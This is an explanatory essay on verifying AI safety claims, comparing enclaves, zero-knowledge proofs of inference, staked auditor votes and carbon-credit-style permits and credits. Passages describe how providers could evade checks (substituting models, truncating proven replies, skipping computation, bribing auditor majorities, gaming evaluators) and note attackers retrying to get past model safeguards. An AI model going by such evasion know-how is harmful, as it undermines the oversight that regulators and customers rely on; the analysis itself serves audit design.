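Even a perfect audit of one set of weights gives little evidence of what a customer receives. Qu, Sun and colleagues warn in *zkGPT* that providers may save money by running smaller models than they claim. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that a provider might compress the model, shorten its reasoning or change its hidden instructions, and that customers can't detect low rates of substitution from the text alone.

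*Attestable Audits* proposes that the customer's model also run in an enclave, which would load weights only if their hash matched that of the audited model. Each reply would come with a signature linking the prompt, the reply, the model and its audit score. A customer who received a dangerous answer could then show a regulator that the audited model produced it.

Frontier developers don't yet offer this. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that none of the four vendors it examined made Nvidia's GPU enclaves available through its API. Microsoft has gone further with a confidential Azure service that publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, on confidential systems for everyday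 use, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the gap between demonstrations and production substantial. Song notes that Nvidia's technology doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

Even if every reply to a customer carried a signature, the developer could still run a different model internally. An insurer worried about that model would need a separate check of the developer's computers.

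### A proof that needs no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that ties the developer to one set of weights. It then runs the model on a prompt and commits to the intermediate numbers too.

The assessor could check the work by repeating it, but random checks take much less computation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. To check whether C is the product of tables A and B, the assessor can pick a random column of numbers v and compare A × (B × v) with C × v. This takes far fewer steps than multiplying A by B. If each entry in v is one of 2 billion equally likely values, a wrong C has at most a 1 in 2 billion chance of passing.

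Modern proof systems apply related checks to the commitments, so the assessor doesn't need the weights. They mask the revealed numbers with random ones, which makes the proof zero-knowledge. The random choices used in the checks usually come from a hash of the commitments, so the developer can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

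y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the reply, F is the model's fixed procedure, W is the committed weights, x is the prompt, and r is a random seed that the developer did not choose. A valid proof shows that these weights gave this reply to this prompt.

Zero-knowledge proofs for language models have progressed quickly. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, by Pal, Zahran and colleagues, still called them infeasible for large models. In March, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reported that an older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. By November, Sable could prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters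 but uses only 16 billion for each token.

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Proving 10,000 requests of that length would take one GPU about 11 days and cost $640.

The price is misleading for a closed model, however, because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them, or two tests of 10,000 requests each, would leak the model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but its proofs take 71 to 93 times as long to generate as a fast commercial system takes to process the same prompt, according to Song.

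Proofs can also cover less than they appear to. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as a complete, shorter one. In the power-station test, a model might decline at first and then explain the attack anyway, so a proof that covers only the opening words would make the answer look like a refusal. A Sable proof covers the whole reply and the rule for when to stop.

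The proof usually covers a copy of the model rather than the one customers use, and this is the hardest problem to avoid. Commercial systems round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so FlashProve and Sable convert the model into a copy that uses only whole numbers. Sable's copy gives the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A developer could solve this by serving the copy to customers, but the customers would get a somewhat less accurate model.

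Song proposes checking the original model instead, by sampling parts of its calculation and allowing for rounding. If half the parts are wrong, ten random samples will include at least one wrong part 99.9% of the time. But a dishonest provider could keep generating proofs privately until one passed, so the strictest version takes 105 samples from each of three groups. At the default settings, a provider could still skip just under half the computation without being caught. Song published the work as an independent researcher, and the main full-proof results are for small models.

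*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs directly to audits. The auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves what score its committed model gets on them. The paper reports a time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, counting only the operations its benchmark covers. As with an enclave, the auditor still has to choose texts that reveal something about safety.

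| Question | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights? | Those whose hash the chip signed | Those behind the developer's commitment, often a whole-number copy |
| Which test? | The code and questions whose hashes the chip signed | The prompts or texts in the claim |
| Which output? | A score or a reply | A score, a reply or part of one |
| What must readers trust? | The chip's manufacturer, the cloud provider and the enclave's software | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof |
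| Does the test measure safety? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Do customers get this model? | Only if an enclave signs their replies | Only if the developer proves their replies |

### Making auditors stake money on their verdicts

Enclaves and proofs don't check an assessor's judgement. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve that judgement by making auditors risk their own money. Its system, SIGIL, covers skills, which are add-ons that give AI agents instructions and tools. The paper cites a scan that found security problems in 37% of 3,984 skills on one marketplace.

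In SIGIL, at least five auditors put down a deposit, separately examine a new skill for an AI agent, and vote on whether it is safe. Each vote counts in proportion to the auditor's reputation, and a skill needs 60% of the weighted vote to pass. A tamper-evident register records each skill that passes. Whenever an agent loads a skill, a program checks it against the register and blocks it if anything has changed. In tests, the program blocked all 250 altered skills, and the local check took less than half a millisecond. SIGIL assumes that the AI provider runs this program honestly, but in an audit of a frontier developer, the provider is the company being audited.

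An auditor earns a reward, R, for voting with the majority and loses a penalty, S, from their deposit for voting against it. In Shen and colleagues' simulation, R is 0.56 credits and S is 1.12. Suppose a developer offers one auditor a bribe, B, to approve a malicious skill, and the other 19 auditors vote truthfully.

| Skill | Auditor votes truthfully | Auditor votes falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | +0.56 | −1.12 |
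| Malicious | +0.56 | B − 1.12 |

An auditor who accepts a bribe of 1 credit ends up 0.12 credits worse off, whereas an honest vote would have earned 0.56. Any bribe smaller than the penalty therefore fails, and the auditor should refuse anything below 1.68 credits. Shen and colleagues assume that a rational developer won't offer more than the penalty. A developer who expected to steal a large sum might offer more, but the other 19 auditors would still reject the skill if only one were bribed.

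Bribing a majority is far more effective. On a committee of five auditors with equal reputations, three bribed auditors can approve the skill. As the majority, they each collect the normal reward as well as the bribe, and the two honest auditors pay the penalty.

The developer may not even have to pay. Suppose it promises 1.70 credits to any auditor who votes "safe" and ends up in the minority. If the skill is rejected, that auditor gets 0.58, slightly more than the 0.56 for an honest vote. If the skill is approved, a "safe" vote earns 0.56 and an honest vote loses 1.12. If every auditor believes the promise and cares only about these payoffs, they all approve the skill and the developer owes nothing. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described this kind of attack in 2015.

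SIGIL reopens a case if a new audit finds that an approved skill was malicious. Each auditor who approved it loses 1.12 credits, and those who voted against it share 40% of the forfeited credits. This may not be enough to reward honest voting. Suppose three of five auditors are going to approve a bad skill, one will oppose it, and the last is undecided. Opposing it costs that auditor 1.12 credits now and returns 0.67 if the skill is later exposed. Approving it earns 0.56 now and costs 1.12 if the skill is exposed. On these payments alone, opposing the skill is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above about 94%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that honest dissenters may not recover their losses in money, and add a reputation bonus.

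Even without bribes, a majority vote among auditors is reliable only if they are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If five auditors are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. If a danger is so well hidden that each has a 40% chance of spotting it, the majority spots it just 32% of the time. If all five use the same scanning software, they tend to make the same mistakes, so their five votes are little more reliable than one.

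This is a serious weakness for AI safety, where most assessors may miss an important danger and an auditor who alone reports it loses money. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors' bonuses depended on whether a technician got the same reading at the chimney, so an auditor could earn a bonus for a correct reading even if every other auditor got it wrong.

Shen and colleagues' evidence doesn't remove the doubt. They simulated collusion by up to 40% of auditors, but never by a majority. If 8 of 20 auditors collude and all have equal reputations, colluders will hold a majority on a random committee of five about 30% of the time. SIGIL reduces this risk by giving new auditors little voting weight, but patient colluders could vote honestly until they built up their reputations. SIGIL's reported false-pass rate of 1.5% comes from six scanning methods with equal votes, and no auditors had money at stake.

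### Which parts of an audit become cheaper

Enclaves and proofs should make it cheaper to confirm which model an assessor tested, to repeat a fixed test after an update, and to notice when a certificate no longer matches the product. For example, a signed hash could be used to check automatically that customers use the model an AAL-2 auditor examined. However, the hash changes as much after a harmless bug fix as after the removal of a safeguard, so someone still has to decide whether the change matters.

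The first test of this kind may be expensive. Trask and colleagues found that reaching legal agreements and reviewing code had replaced computing as the main obstacle. Later tests could reuse much of that work, so developers that update their models often should save the most.

Hardware and cryptography don't replace the expensive judgements in an assessment. Hashes can't show whether training gave a model a reason to deceive, and an assessor still has to write realistic requests, try hard to bring out dangerous capabilities, interview staff and decide whether a safety case makes sense.

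Signing every customer's reply can raise a certificate's value if some unsafe systems pass because developers submit a different model from the one they sell, but not if they all pass because the tests are weak. In the earlier example, a certificate with a false-pass rate of 20% was worth 0.075 per deal. If half of those false passes came from submitting a different model, signatures could cut the rate to 10% and raise the certificate's value to 0.275.

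## What do carbon credits show about pricing hard-to-check claims?

There is no market in AI safety credits to study, but companies have been buying carbon credits for about two decades. Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project removed from the air or kept out of it. In the voluntary carbon market, companies choose to buy credits to offset their own emissions, then "retire" them so that nobody can use them again. Buyers retired 168 million credits in 2025 and spent $1.04 billion, according to *State of Carbon Credits 2025*, a report by Sylvera, which rates credits. Whether the tonne is real is a credence attribute, because a company learns nothing about the project by retiring the credit.

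### How a forest becomes a credit

Suppose a project developer wants credits for protecting a forest. It predicts that the forest would lose 700 hectares this year without protection, and this prediction is the baseline. Satellite images later show a loss of 200 hectares, so the developer claims to have saved 500. If clearing a hectare releases 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the project has avoided 250,000 tonnes.

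The developer then has to make a deduction for leakage, because some of the loggers may simply have moved to another forest. In a review of 75 forest projects, the average deductions for leakage added up to 7%, according to West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*. The calculation is

reduction = B − (P + L)

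where B is baseline emissions, P is the project's actual emissions and L is leakage. Here that gives 350,000 − (100,000 + 17,500) = 232,500 tonnes. The protected trees could still burn down later, which would reverse the benefit, so some credits go into a "buffer pool" as insurance. If a tenth go into the pool, the developer has about 209,000 credits to sell.

An auditor checks the figures against rules written by a standard-setter, such as Verra, the largest in the market. Verra then issues the credits on its registry. The developer hires the auditor, as the Gujarat factories used to hire theirs, and standard-setters typically charge a fee for each credit they issue. So none of the three earns more when fewer credits are issued.

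### Why the baseline is the weak point

The auditor can confirm from satellite images that the forest lost 200 hectares. The 700 is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without the project, and nobody can observe it. Errors in the baseline also cause proportionally larger errors in the number of credits. If the forest would have lost 300 hectares, the project saved 100, so a baseline 2.3 times the correct figure has produced five times as many credits as it should have. If the forest would have lost 200 hectares anyway, the project changed nothing, and its credits fail the test of additionality, which requires that the benefit would not have occurred without them.

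Developers predicted deforestation partly from what had happened in "reference areas" they chose. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, examined these areas for 17 projects and found that they were generally easier to reach than the projects and already had less forest. One project in Peru took an average of 25.5 hours to reach, while its reference area took 13.8. People tend to clear accessible forest sooner, so such comparisons overstate the risk to the project's forest.

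Some developers may have inflated their baselines on purpose, and others may have forecast badly. West and colleagues' 2025 review cites a test of nine projects' forecasting models against past deforestation. The most accurate model scored 11.7%, and three scored below 1%. Developers also know more than certifiers about which forests are in danger, and it is cheap to protect a forest that nobody planned to cut down.

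### The dispute over forest credits

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), West, Wunder and colleagues tested the baselines of projects in six countries. For each project, they combined unprotected areas in the same country into a "synthetic control", weighting the areas so that their combined deforestation matched the project's before it began. Deforestation in the control after that date estimates what the project's forest would have lost without the project.

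West and colleagues found some evidence of reduced deforestation at only six of the 26 sites they analysed. The 18 projects with enough public data were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but West and colleagues estimated that only 5.5 million of these, or 6.2%, matched real reductions. (The figure was 6.1% in the version *Science* published that August.) Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects, more than 2.5 times the estimated 5.5 million.

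The industry objected. Verra's *Response to new West et al. study in Science magazine* (2023) pointed out that the study covered only 24 of its 93 registered forest projects and said that extending the results to the rest was unwarranted. *Response to West* (Graham and Philipson, 2023), written at the project developer Permian Global, argued that West and colleagues had not shown that synthetic controls were more accurate than the developers' own methods.

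The most detailed reply came from Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Several of its authors work for Space Intelligence, a satellite-mapping company, and one belongs to an advisory group at Verra. They made three main criticisms:

- **The map missed too much.** If a map detects a share R_d of real clearing and wrongly marks a share R_f of standing forest as cleared, it shrinks the difference between two sites to R_d − R_f of its true size. In drier parts of Africa these shares were 0.19 and 0.08, so a project that saved 100 hectares would appear to have saved 11. In wet tropical forest it would appear to have saved 83.
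- **The controls were poor matches.** One project lies in dense Congolese rainforest, but three of its four comparison areas were mostly savanna. Removing a single filter from the method reversed the result for seven sites.
- **The sums were wrong.** West and colleagues had compared real reductions with the credits that developers expected, not the smaller number they received. They had also overstated baseline deforestation.

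Correcting the calculations raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. Also adjusting for the map error in wet forest would raise it to about 12%. The criticisms therefore cast serious doubt on the results for individual projects, especially in drier parts of Africa, but much less on the conclusion that developers received far too many credits.

Later studies support that conclusion. A separate team's 2025 study, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues), covered 52 projects in 12 countries. It linked 35 million of 228 million credits, about 15%, to real reductions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Study reveals most forest-based carbon credits lack real climate impact*.

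Swinfield, West and colleagues combined six evaluations of 44 projects and found that 36 of the projects had slowed deforestation, though often not by a statistically significant amount. In total, developers had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. The average project overclaimed by a factor of 4.1. The overall figure is higher because some of the projects that issued the most credits exaggerated the most, so a buyer who picked a credit at random would have done worse than one who picked a project at random.

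They also tested the complaint about maps. A European dataset detected more deforestation inside the project areas than the developers' own maps did. This shows that over-crediting also appears with maps that don't have the alleged fault, though it doesn't settle whether the different map that West and colleagues used in 2023 has it.

Another objection was that outsiders overlook local threats, such as a dispute over who owns the land. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) found that 23 projects had together claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence supported. They calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the excess. The strongest factor they could measure was how easy the forest was to reach. Even if a hidden factor were three times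 as strong, six of the 23 projects would still have inflated claims.

### How many credits were real?

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, looked beyond forests. They combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, each of which compared the projects with a control group, past data or scientific benchmarks. Of 972 million credits, they estimated that 812 million did not represent real reductions, which leaves about 16% that did. If all credits cost $5, a real tonne would therefore cost about $31, since 5 ÷ 0.16 = 31.25. The cost varies greatly by project type:

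| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Cost of a real tonne at $5 per credit |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas | 68% | $7 |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% | $20 |
| Destroying SF6, another waste gas | 16% | $30 |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | $46 |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction found | No meaningful price |
| Improved forest management in the US | No significant reduction found | No meaningful price |

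These shares are rough. Probst and colleagues counted statistically insignificant reductions as zero, which may understate the share of credits that are real, but ignored the risk that forests burn down later, which overstates it. For 26 forest projects that two research groups both studied, one group's estimates implied that 10.5% of credits were real and the other's implied 18.5%. The figures also come from older projects, so they may not hold for credits on sale today.

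The waste-gas projects show that credits can encourage factories to produce more waste, even when measurement is accurate. HFC-23 and SF6 are powerful greenhouse gases, and a factory usually has no business reason to destroy them unless someone pays or a regulator insists, so additionality is likely. But credits made the waste valuable. Two factories made less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits, and plants in Russia abruptly made more waste gas once this would earn them more credits.

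Cookstove projects show the value of better measurement. Most developers estimate fuel savings partly from surveys, and households may give the answers they think the developer wants. In a randomised trial of one project in India, 40% of households that received an efficient stove kept using their old one, and the researchers found no significant fall in fuel use. Methods that meter the stove or its fuel had the lowest risk of over-crediting.

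### Ratings, labels and new rules

The controversy over forest credits helped cut the value of the voluntary market by more than $1.1 billion in 2023, according to Swinfield and colleagues. It also gave buyers a reason to want a second opinion, which companies such as Sylvera, Calyx Global and MSCI now provide by rating credits, often with letter grades like those for bonds. Separately, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market labels credits that meet its Core Carbon Principles. Sylvera's *Q1 2026 Carbon Data Snapshot* (2026) puts the label's share at 18%, up from less than 3% in 2023.

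The newer checkers share some of the auditors' problems. As West and colleagues noted in 2025, a rating agency that takes money from project developers has the same conflict of interest as an auditor. Technical experts resigned from the Integrity Council in 2024 after disputed decisions to endorse some forest methods. Raters can't observe the counterfactual either, though they can reject the developer's choice of reference area.

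Verra has also changed its rules. Under a method published in November 2023, it manages the setting of baselines itself, according to Third World Network. Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy* adds that Verra cut the life of a baseline from ten years to six, because the past predicts the future only for a limited time. In January 2026 the first credits under this method were still nearing release. Swinfield and colleagues think that such reforms are necessary but not enough, and that certifiers should issue credits only after comparing the project with a credible control area. That would make the claims more accurate, but developers would have to wait longer for their money.

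Counting credits accurately would also raise their price. A project that needs $5 million could sell a million credits at $5 each or, if only 16% of them are real, 160,000 at $31.25. The second option works only if buyers will pay about six times as much for a credit they can believe. Swinfield and colleagues want far fewer credits sold at a higher price, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*.

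### Do buyers pay more for claims that are easier to check?

Buyers pay more for credits with good ratings. The average credit cost $3.50 in 2025, down from $4.30 the year before, according to MSCI's *Carbon Credits Come of Age in 2025*. The price of credits rated BBB or above rose from $5.60 to $6.80, while the average for lower-rated credits fell from about $2.70 to $1.70. By the end of the year, the premium for higher-rated credits had reached about 360%.

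Sylvera's figures are higher. In the first quarter of 2026, it put the average credit at $5.69 and the average for credits rated BBB or above at $20.10. The two companies each use their own ratings and price data, so the difference is not evidence that prices rose.

By MSCI's 2025 averages, a highly rated carbon credit costs four times as much as a low-rated one. Highly rated credits are therefore a cheaper way to buy a real tonne only if they are more than four times as likely to be real. For example, if 16% of low-rated credits are real, more than 64% of highly rated ones would have to be real.

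However, a rating mostly reflects how good a credit seems, not how easily someone could check it. The premium also partly reflects which types of project earn high ratings. In Sylvera's data, highly rated credits cost 3.5 times as much as the average credit of any type. Among tree-planting projects alone, highly rated credits cost less than twice as much as lower-rated ones in 2025, averaging about $26 compared with $14.

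Even that smaller gap has several possible causes. Fastmarkets' *Voluntary carbon prices and news* lists location, age and side benefits among the features that can affect a credit's value. Highly rated credits have also been in short supply for three years. Eligibility for CORSIA, the aviation offset scheme, can bring in airlines as buyers.

Many buyers seem to want things other than easy verification. Forest credits are among the hardest to check, yet 87% of sellers surveyed in late 2025 for Ecosystem Marketplace's *VCM Demand Outlook in 2026* said that inquiries about forestry and land use dominated demand. Sellers also reported that buyers now regard benefits to wildlife and local communities as essential.

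Newer ways of removing carbon, such as machines that filter it from the air, can often be measured more directly, and their credits tend to be expensive. But the technology is expensive too, and Microsoft bought more than 80% of these credits in 2024 and 2025, according to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*. Their price may therefore reflect one company's strategy more than a general demand for measurable claims.

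These price averages are good evidence that a favourable rating raises a credit's price, but weak evidence that easier verification does. A better test of verification's effect would compare the prices of cookstove credits from metered and surveyed projects of the same age in the same country, which none of these averages does.

### What carries over to AI safety

The baseline problem would affect any AI credit that pays for a reduction in risk. For example, if a government rewarded developers for delaying dangerous models, a developer could announce an early release date it never meant to keep, release the model when it had always planned to, and claim a credit for the delay. A credit for meeting a fixed standard avoids this problem. An assessor can certify that a model refused 10,000 hostile requests without knowing how it would have behaved without the credit. The government might still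 pay for safeguards the developer would have built anyway, but the certificate would be accurate.

An AI credit could also reproduce the waste-gas problem. If developers earned credits for each dangerous capability they removed from a model, they would have a reason to train more of those capabilities into it first.

Carbon buyers often have little reason to insist on accuracy. A company with worthless credits can still advertise itself as carbon neutral until a court or newspaper challenges the claim, while the harm falls on everyone else. A developer that bought safety credits to satisfy a regulator would likewise have little reason to insist on accuracy, and would probably choose the cheapest ones. An insurer would be more careful, at least about losses that its policy covers.

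Over-crediting may last longer in AI because outsiders can check less. West and colleagues could study satellite images of forests without the project developers' permission, and their critics could repeat the analysis. Researchers can't independently examine the models that AI companies use internally. Regulators could withhold part of a credit until they had a year of incident records, much as Swinfield and colleagues want certifiers to wait for evidence from forests. This could work for frequent failures, but not for rare ones such as a blackout.

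The biggest difference between carbon credits and safety claims is that carbon has a common physical unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted, so Probst and colleagues could add up credits from thousands of projects and estimate what share was real. A buyer who believes their figure can compensate by retiring about six credits for every tonne it emits. Safety claims can't be added up because there is no common measure for a lower rate of answering hostile requests and better protection against the theft of a model's weights. A developer therefore can't make up for doubtful safety certificates by collecting more of them. Regulators can count the computation used to train a model, which makes it a natural unit for tradable permits, but a model trained with twice as much computation is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

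## Could credits for AI safety be traded?

A developer could sell a safety credit only if somebody else had a use for it. Proposals for such trades cover three different things. A **permit** allows its holder to do something risky, such as train a very large model. A **credit for reducing risk** records that somebody beat a baseline, and the buyer can count the improvement towards its own obligations. A **certificate for past safety work** lets its buyer claim some of the recognition for finished work, but gives no right to take a risk.

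| | Permit | Credit for reducing risk | Certificate for past work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely buyers | Developers that want to train more | Developers that fall short of a standard | Philanthropists and investors |
| What someone has to measure | How much of the risky activity took place | The improvement over a baseline | How useful the work turned out to be |
| Closest precedent | Europe's carbon allowances | "Off-cycle" credits for American cars | Prizes |

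### Permits for large training runs

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposed risk-weighted compute permits in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026). A regulator would identify high-stakes training runs by the amount of computation and signs of a model's capability, and cap the total computation for such runs over some period. Developers would need permits, which the regulator could auction and developers could resell. Independent evaluations would determine a risk multiplier, so a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and escalating penalties would discourage cheating.

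Christoph gives no prices, so suppose a permit costs $5 million and a run needs 10 of them before the multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.8, the developer needs 8 permits and pays $40 million. With 1.2, it needs 12 and pays $60 million. The evaluator's judgement can therefore change the developer's cost by $20 million.

If the safeguards that earn the lower multiplier cost $12 million, it makes financial sense for the developer to build them. But if it can get the same multiplier by spending $2 million on a friendlier evaluator, or on training the model to do well in the evaluator's tests, it will save more money that way. The amount at stake also grows with the size of the run. At 100 permits it is $200 million, hundreds of times what Brundage and colleagues think a basic audit costs. A regulator would have good reason to choose the evaluators itself and recheck their work, as in Gujarat.

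Lenient evaluators would also loosen the cap. If the regulator issues 100 permits, developers can use 125 units of computation when the average multiplier is 0.8, but only 83 when it is 1.2. The regulator could prevent this by rescaling the multipliers to average 1, but then every developer would gain from a rival's bad rating.

The computation itself is easier to measure. Christoph points out that cloud providers already log and bill it. But frontier developers run much of their work on dedicated hardware, and a regulator would also need to know what the computation was for. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computation between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen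 (2026) doubt that the basic version of such reporting would withstand determined cheating, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. In the example, a 6% error in the size of the run is worth $3 million, far less than the $20 million that depends on the multiplier.

Random audits need large penalties to deter cheating. If a developer saves $60 million by hiding a run, and auditors examine one run in ten and never miss anything, the penalty has to exceed $600 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the savings. Christoph also worries that developers will split a large run into pieces below the threshold, and that governments could use the monitoring to watch private research.

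### Limits and prices on everyday use

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a scheme that sounds similar but has a different purpose. They want AI companies to use less electricity, and they want small, efficient companies to earn money by selling spare allowances to wasteful ones. Their scheme covers only inference, the computation that a model uses to answer its users, because they think a cap on training would harm research. Each company gets free allowances:

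A = O × B × C

O is the computation the company does, B is a benchmark for electricity per unit of computation, and C is an adjustment that could, for example, reward clean energy. A company that does 100 units of computation with a benchmark of 1 gets 100 allowances. If it uses only 0.8 units of electricity per unit of computation, it has 20 allowances left to sell.

Bornstein and Bedi also model how much computation a company chooses. If a is the cost of a unit of computation, b is the price of the allowance it uses up, and k describes how quickly extra computation stops improving the results, the company uses

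x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Without the scheme, b is zero, and with k = 1 and a = 0.01 the company uses 10 units. An allowance price of 0.01 cuts this to about 7. But the model holds the number of free allowances fixed, while under the formula a company that computes more receives more allowances in later years. This weakens the incentive to cut back and means the total isn't firmly capped.

The scheme would do little for safety, because training is exempt and a model that answered dangerous requests efficiently would earn spare allowances. Bornstein and Bedi's survey of alternatives includes a more relevant idea, in which a company would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. A deposit could also help with Christoph's permits, which a developer needs before there is a finished model to test. The regulator could charge the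 full $60 million in advance and refund $20 million if the tests went well.

"Risk Tokens" are a proposed surcharge on risky requests to AI models, and despite the name, nobody would trade them. Software would classify each request, and the price would rise steeply for someone who kept asking about making toxins, for example. The idea rests on the claim that attackers often need 50 to 500 attempts to get past a model's safeguards, at a total cost of only a few dollars. Suppose the first flagged request costs 2 cents and each one after it costs 2% more. An attacker who needs 500 attempts pays about $20,000, instead of $10 at a flat 2 cents each. But one who succeeds after 50 pays only $1.69, and one who uses a stolen account pays nothing. Legitimate biologists would pay too, unless they got an exemption. And if the software can recognise a dangerous request well enough to charge for it, the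 developer could usually refuse it instead.

### Credits for what the standard test missed

American car regulation provides a working example of a credit for reducing risk. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked greenhouse gas emissions with two laboratory driving tests, which missed some real savings. For example, the tests ran with the lights off, so they missed the savings from efficient headlights. From the 2012 model year, carmakers could claim off-cycle credits for such features. J. J. Keller's *EPA reverses Endangerment Finding, scraps GHG emission standards for vehicles* lists among them efficient exterior lighting, waste heat recovery, ventilated seats and start-stop systems, which switch the engine off when the car stops.

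Carmakers could prove the saving with extra tests, but EPA soon added a list of standard features with fixed credit values. A good start-stop system earned a car a credit of 2.5 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. EPA assumed that a car would travel 195,264 miles in its life, so a carmaker that fitted the system to 100,000 cars earned about 48,800 tonnes of credit. It could use the credit to offset its less efficient models or sell it to a competitor.

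The fixed values made the credits easy to verify, since an inspector only had to confirm that the car had the feature. But the credits did not depend on the fuel actually saved, so a carmaker kept the same credit even if a driver turned start-stop off on every journey. EPA limited this problem by capping a carmaker's credits from the list, at first to an average of 10 grams per mile across its fleet. In 2024 it decided to phase the credits out by the 2033 model year.

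Off-cycle credits ended much sooner, in February 2026, when EPA abolished all of them together with its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, according to EPA's *President Trump and Administrator Zeldin Deliver Single Largest Deregulatory Action* (2026). Mondaq's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* adds that the rule removed the provisions for trading credits but did not change the separate federal fuel-economy standards. Critics had complained that the credits let carmakers meet the standards only on paper, but EPA justified the repeal mainly by arguing that it had no legal authority to set the standards. The repeal is therefore little evidence of how well the credits worked.

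An AI regulator could copy the list. If the standard test measured how often a model refuses hostile requests, the regulator could give a fixed credit for a safeguard the test would miss, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of the model's weights. Like the start-stop credit, this one would be easy to check but only loosely tied to results. Its value would also depend on politics. Carmakers bought credits because they had to meet a standard, and once EPA repealed it, nobody needed credits to comply.

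### Paying for safety work after it has succeeded

Useful research is often easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Impact certificates let funders wait until then to pay. A researcher sells a claim to the credit for a project, in whole or in shares, and the buyer can later resell it. Suppose a researcher needs $50,000 to build a tool for detecting deception in models. An investor thinks there is a 20% chance that the tool will prove useful and that a philanthropist will then pay $400,000 for the certificate. The expected payment is $80,000, so the investor expects to profit by funding the work. If the tool fails, the investor loses the $50,000 and the philanthropist pays nothing.

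Trials have been small. In 2015 Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who both later became prominent in AI safety, bought certificates for charitable projects that were already complete. In 2023 the funding platform Manifund let investors buy shares in essays entered for a contest on AI risk run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. Any prize money would go to the shareholders. This tested how trading could work, but the judges picked good essays and did not estimate how much each had reduced the risk from AI.

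Certificates can encourage reckless projects, because their price can't fall below zero. A project with an even chance of doing $1 million of good or $3 million of harm does $1 million of harm on average. But if a philanthropist will pay $1 million for the good outcome and the investor owes nothing for the bad one, the certificate is worth $500,000 before the outcome is known. Buyers could refuse to pay for projects that were a bad bet at the start, but they would then have to make the kind of forecast that certificates were meant to avoid.

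Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that legitimate safety work can also make models more capable, and that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. A buyer who sees only the safety benefit would pay too much.

### What would it cost to offset a chatbot subscription?

Someone who pays for a chatbot could try to cancel out the harm by donating to AI safety, much as a passenger might buy a carbon offset for a flight. One informal model from 2025 puts the price at 87 cents for every dollar of subscription, or about $17 a month for a $20 plan. It assumes that:

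- each dollar of revenue raises an AI company's valuation by several dollars, with $7 as a middle estimate
- the company raises and spends 5% to 20% of that extra valuation
- frontier AI companies will spend $66 billion in 2026
- the harm from all this spending could be offset by 10 to 100 times what the AI safety community now spends, which is $30 million to $100 million a year

The last assumption matters most. If a full offset costs $5 billion, a dollar of subscription adds about 70 cents of spending, and the buyer's share of the bill is 0.70 × 5 ÷ 66, or about 5 cents. The model's median is 6 cents, but its average is 87 cents because it includes some chance of much higher costs. The model's author admits having no clue what a full offset costs and calls the assumption that money alone could make AI safe clearly false.

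The calculation assumes that some sum would cancel all the harm and divides up that sum, without estimating how much a subscription raises the risk or how much a donation lowers it. The donation might also pay for research that speeds up AI, or for work that somebody else would have funded. The result is better treated as a suggested donation than as the price of an offset, and even then it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

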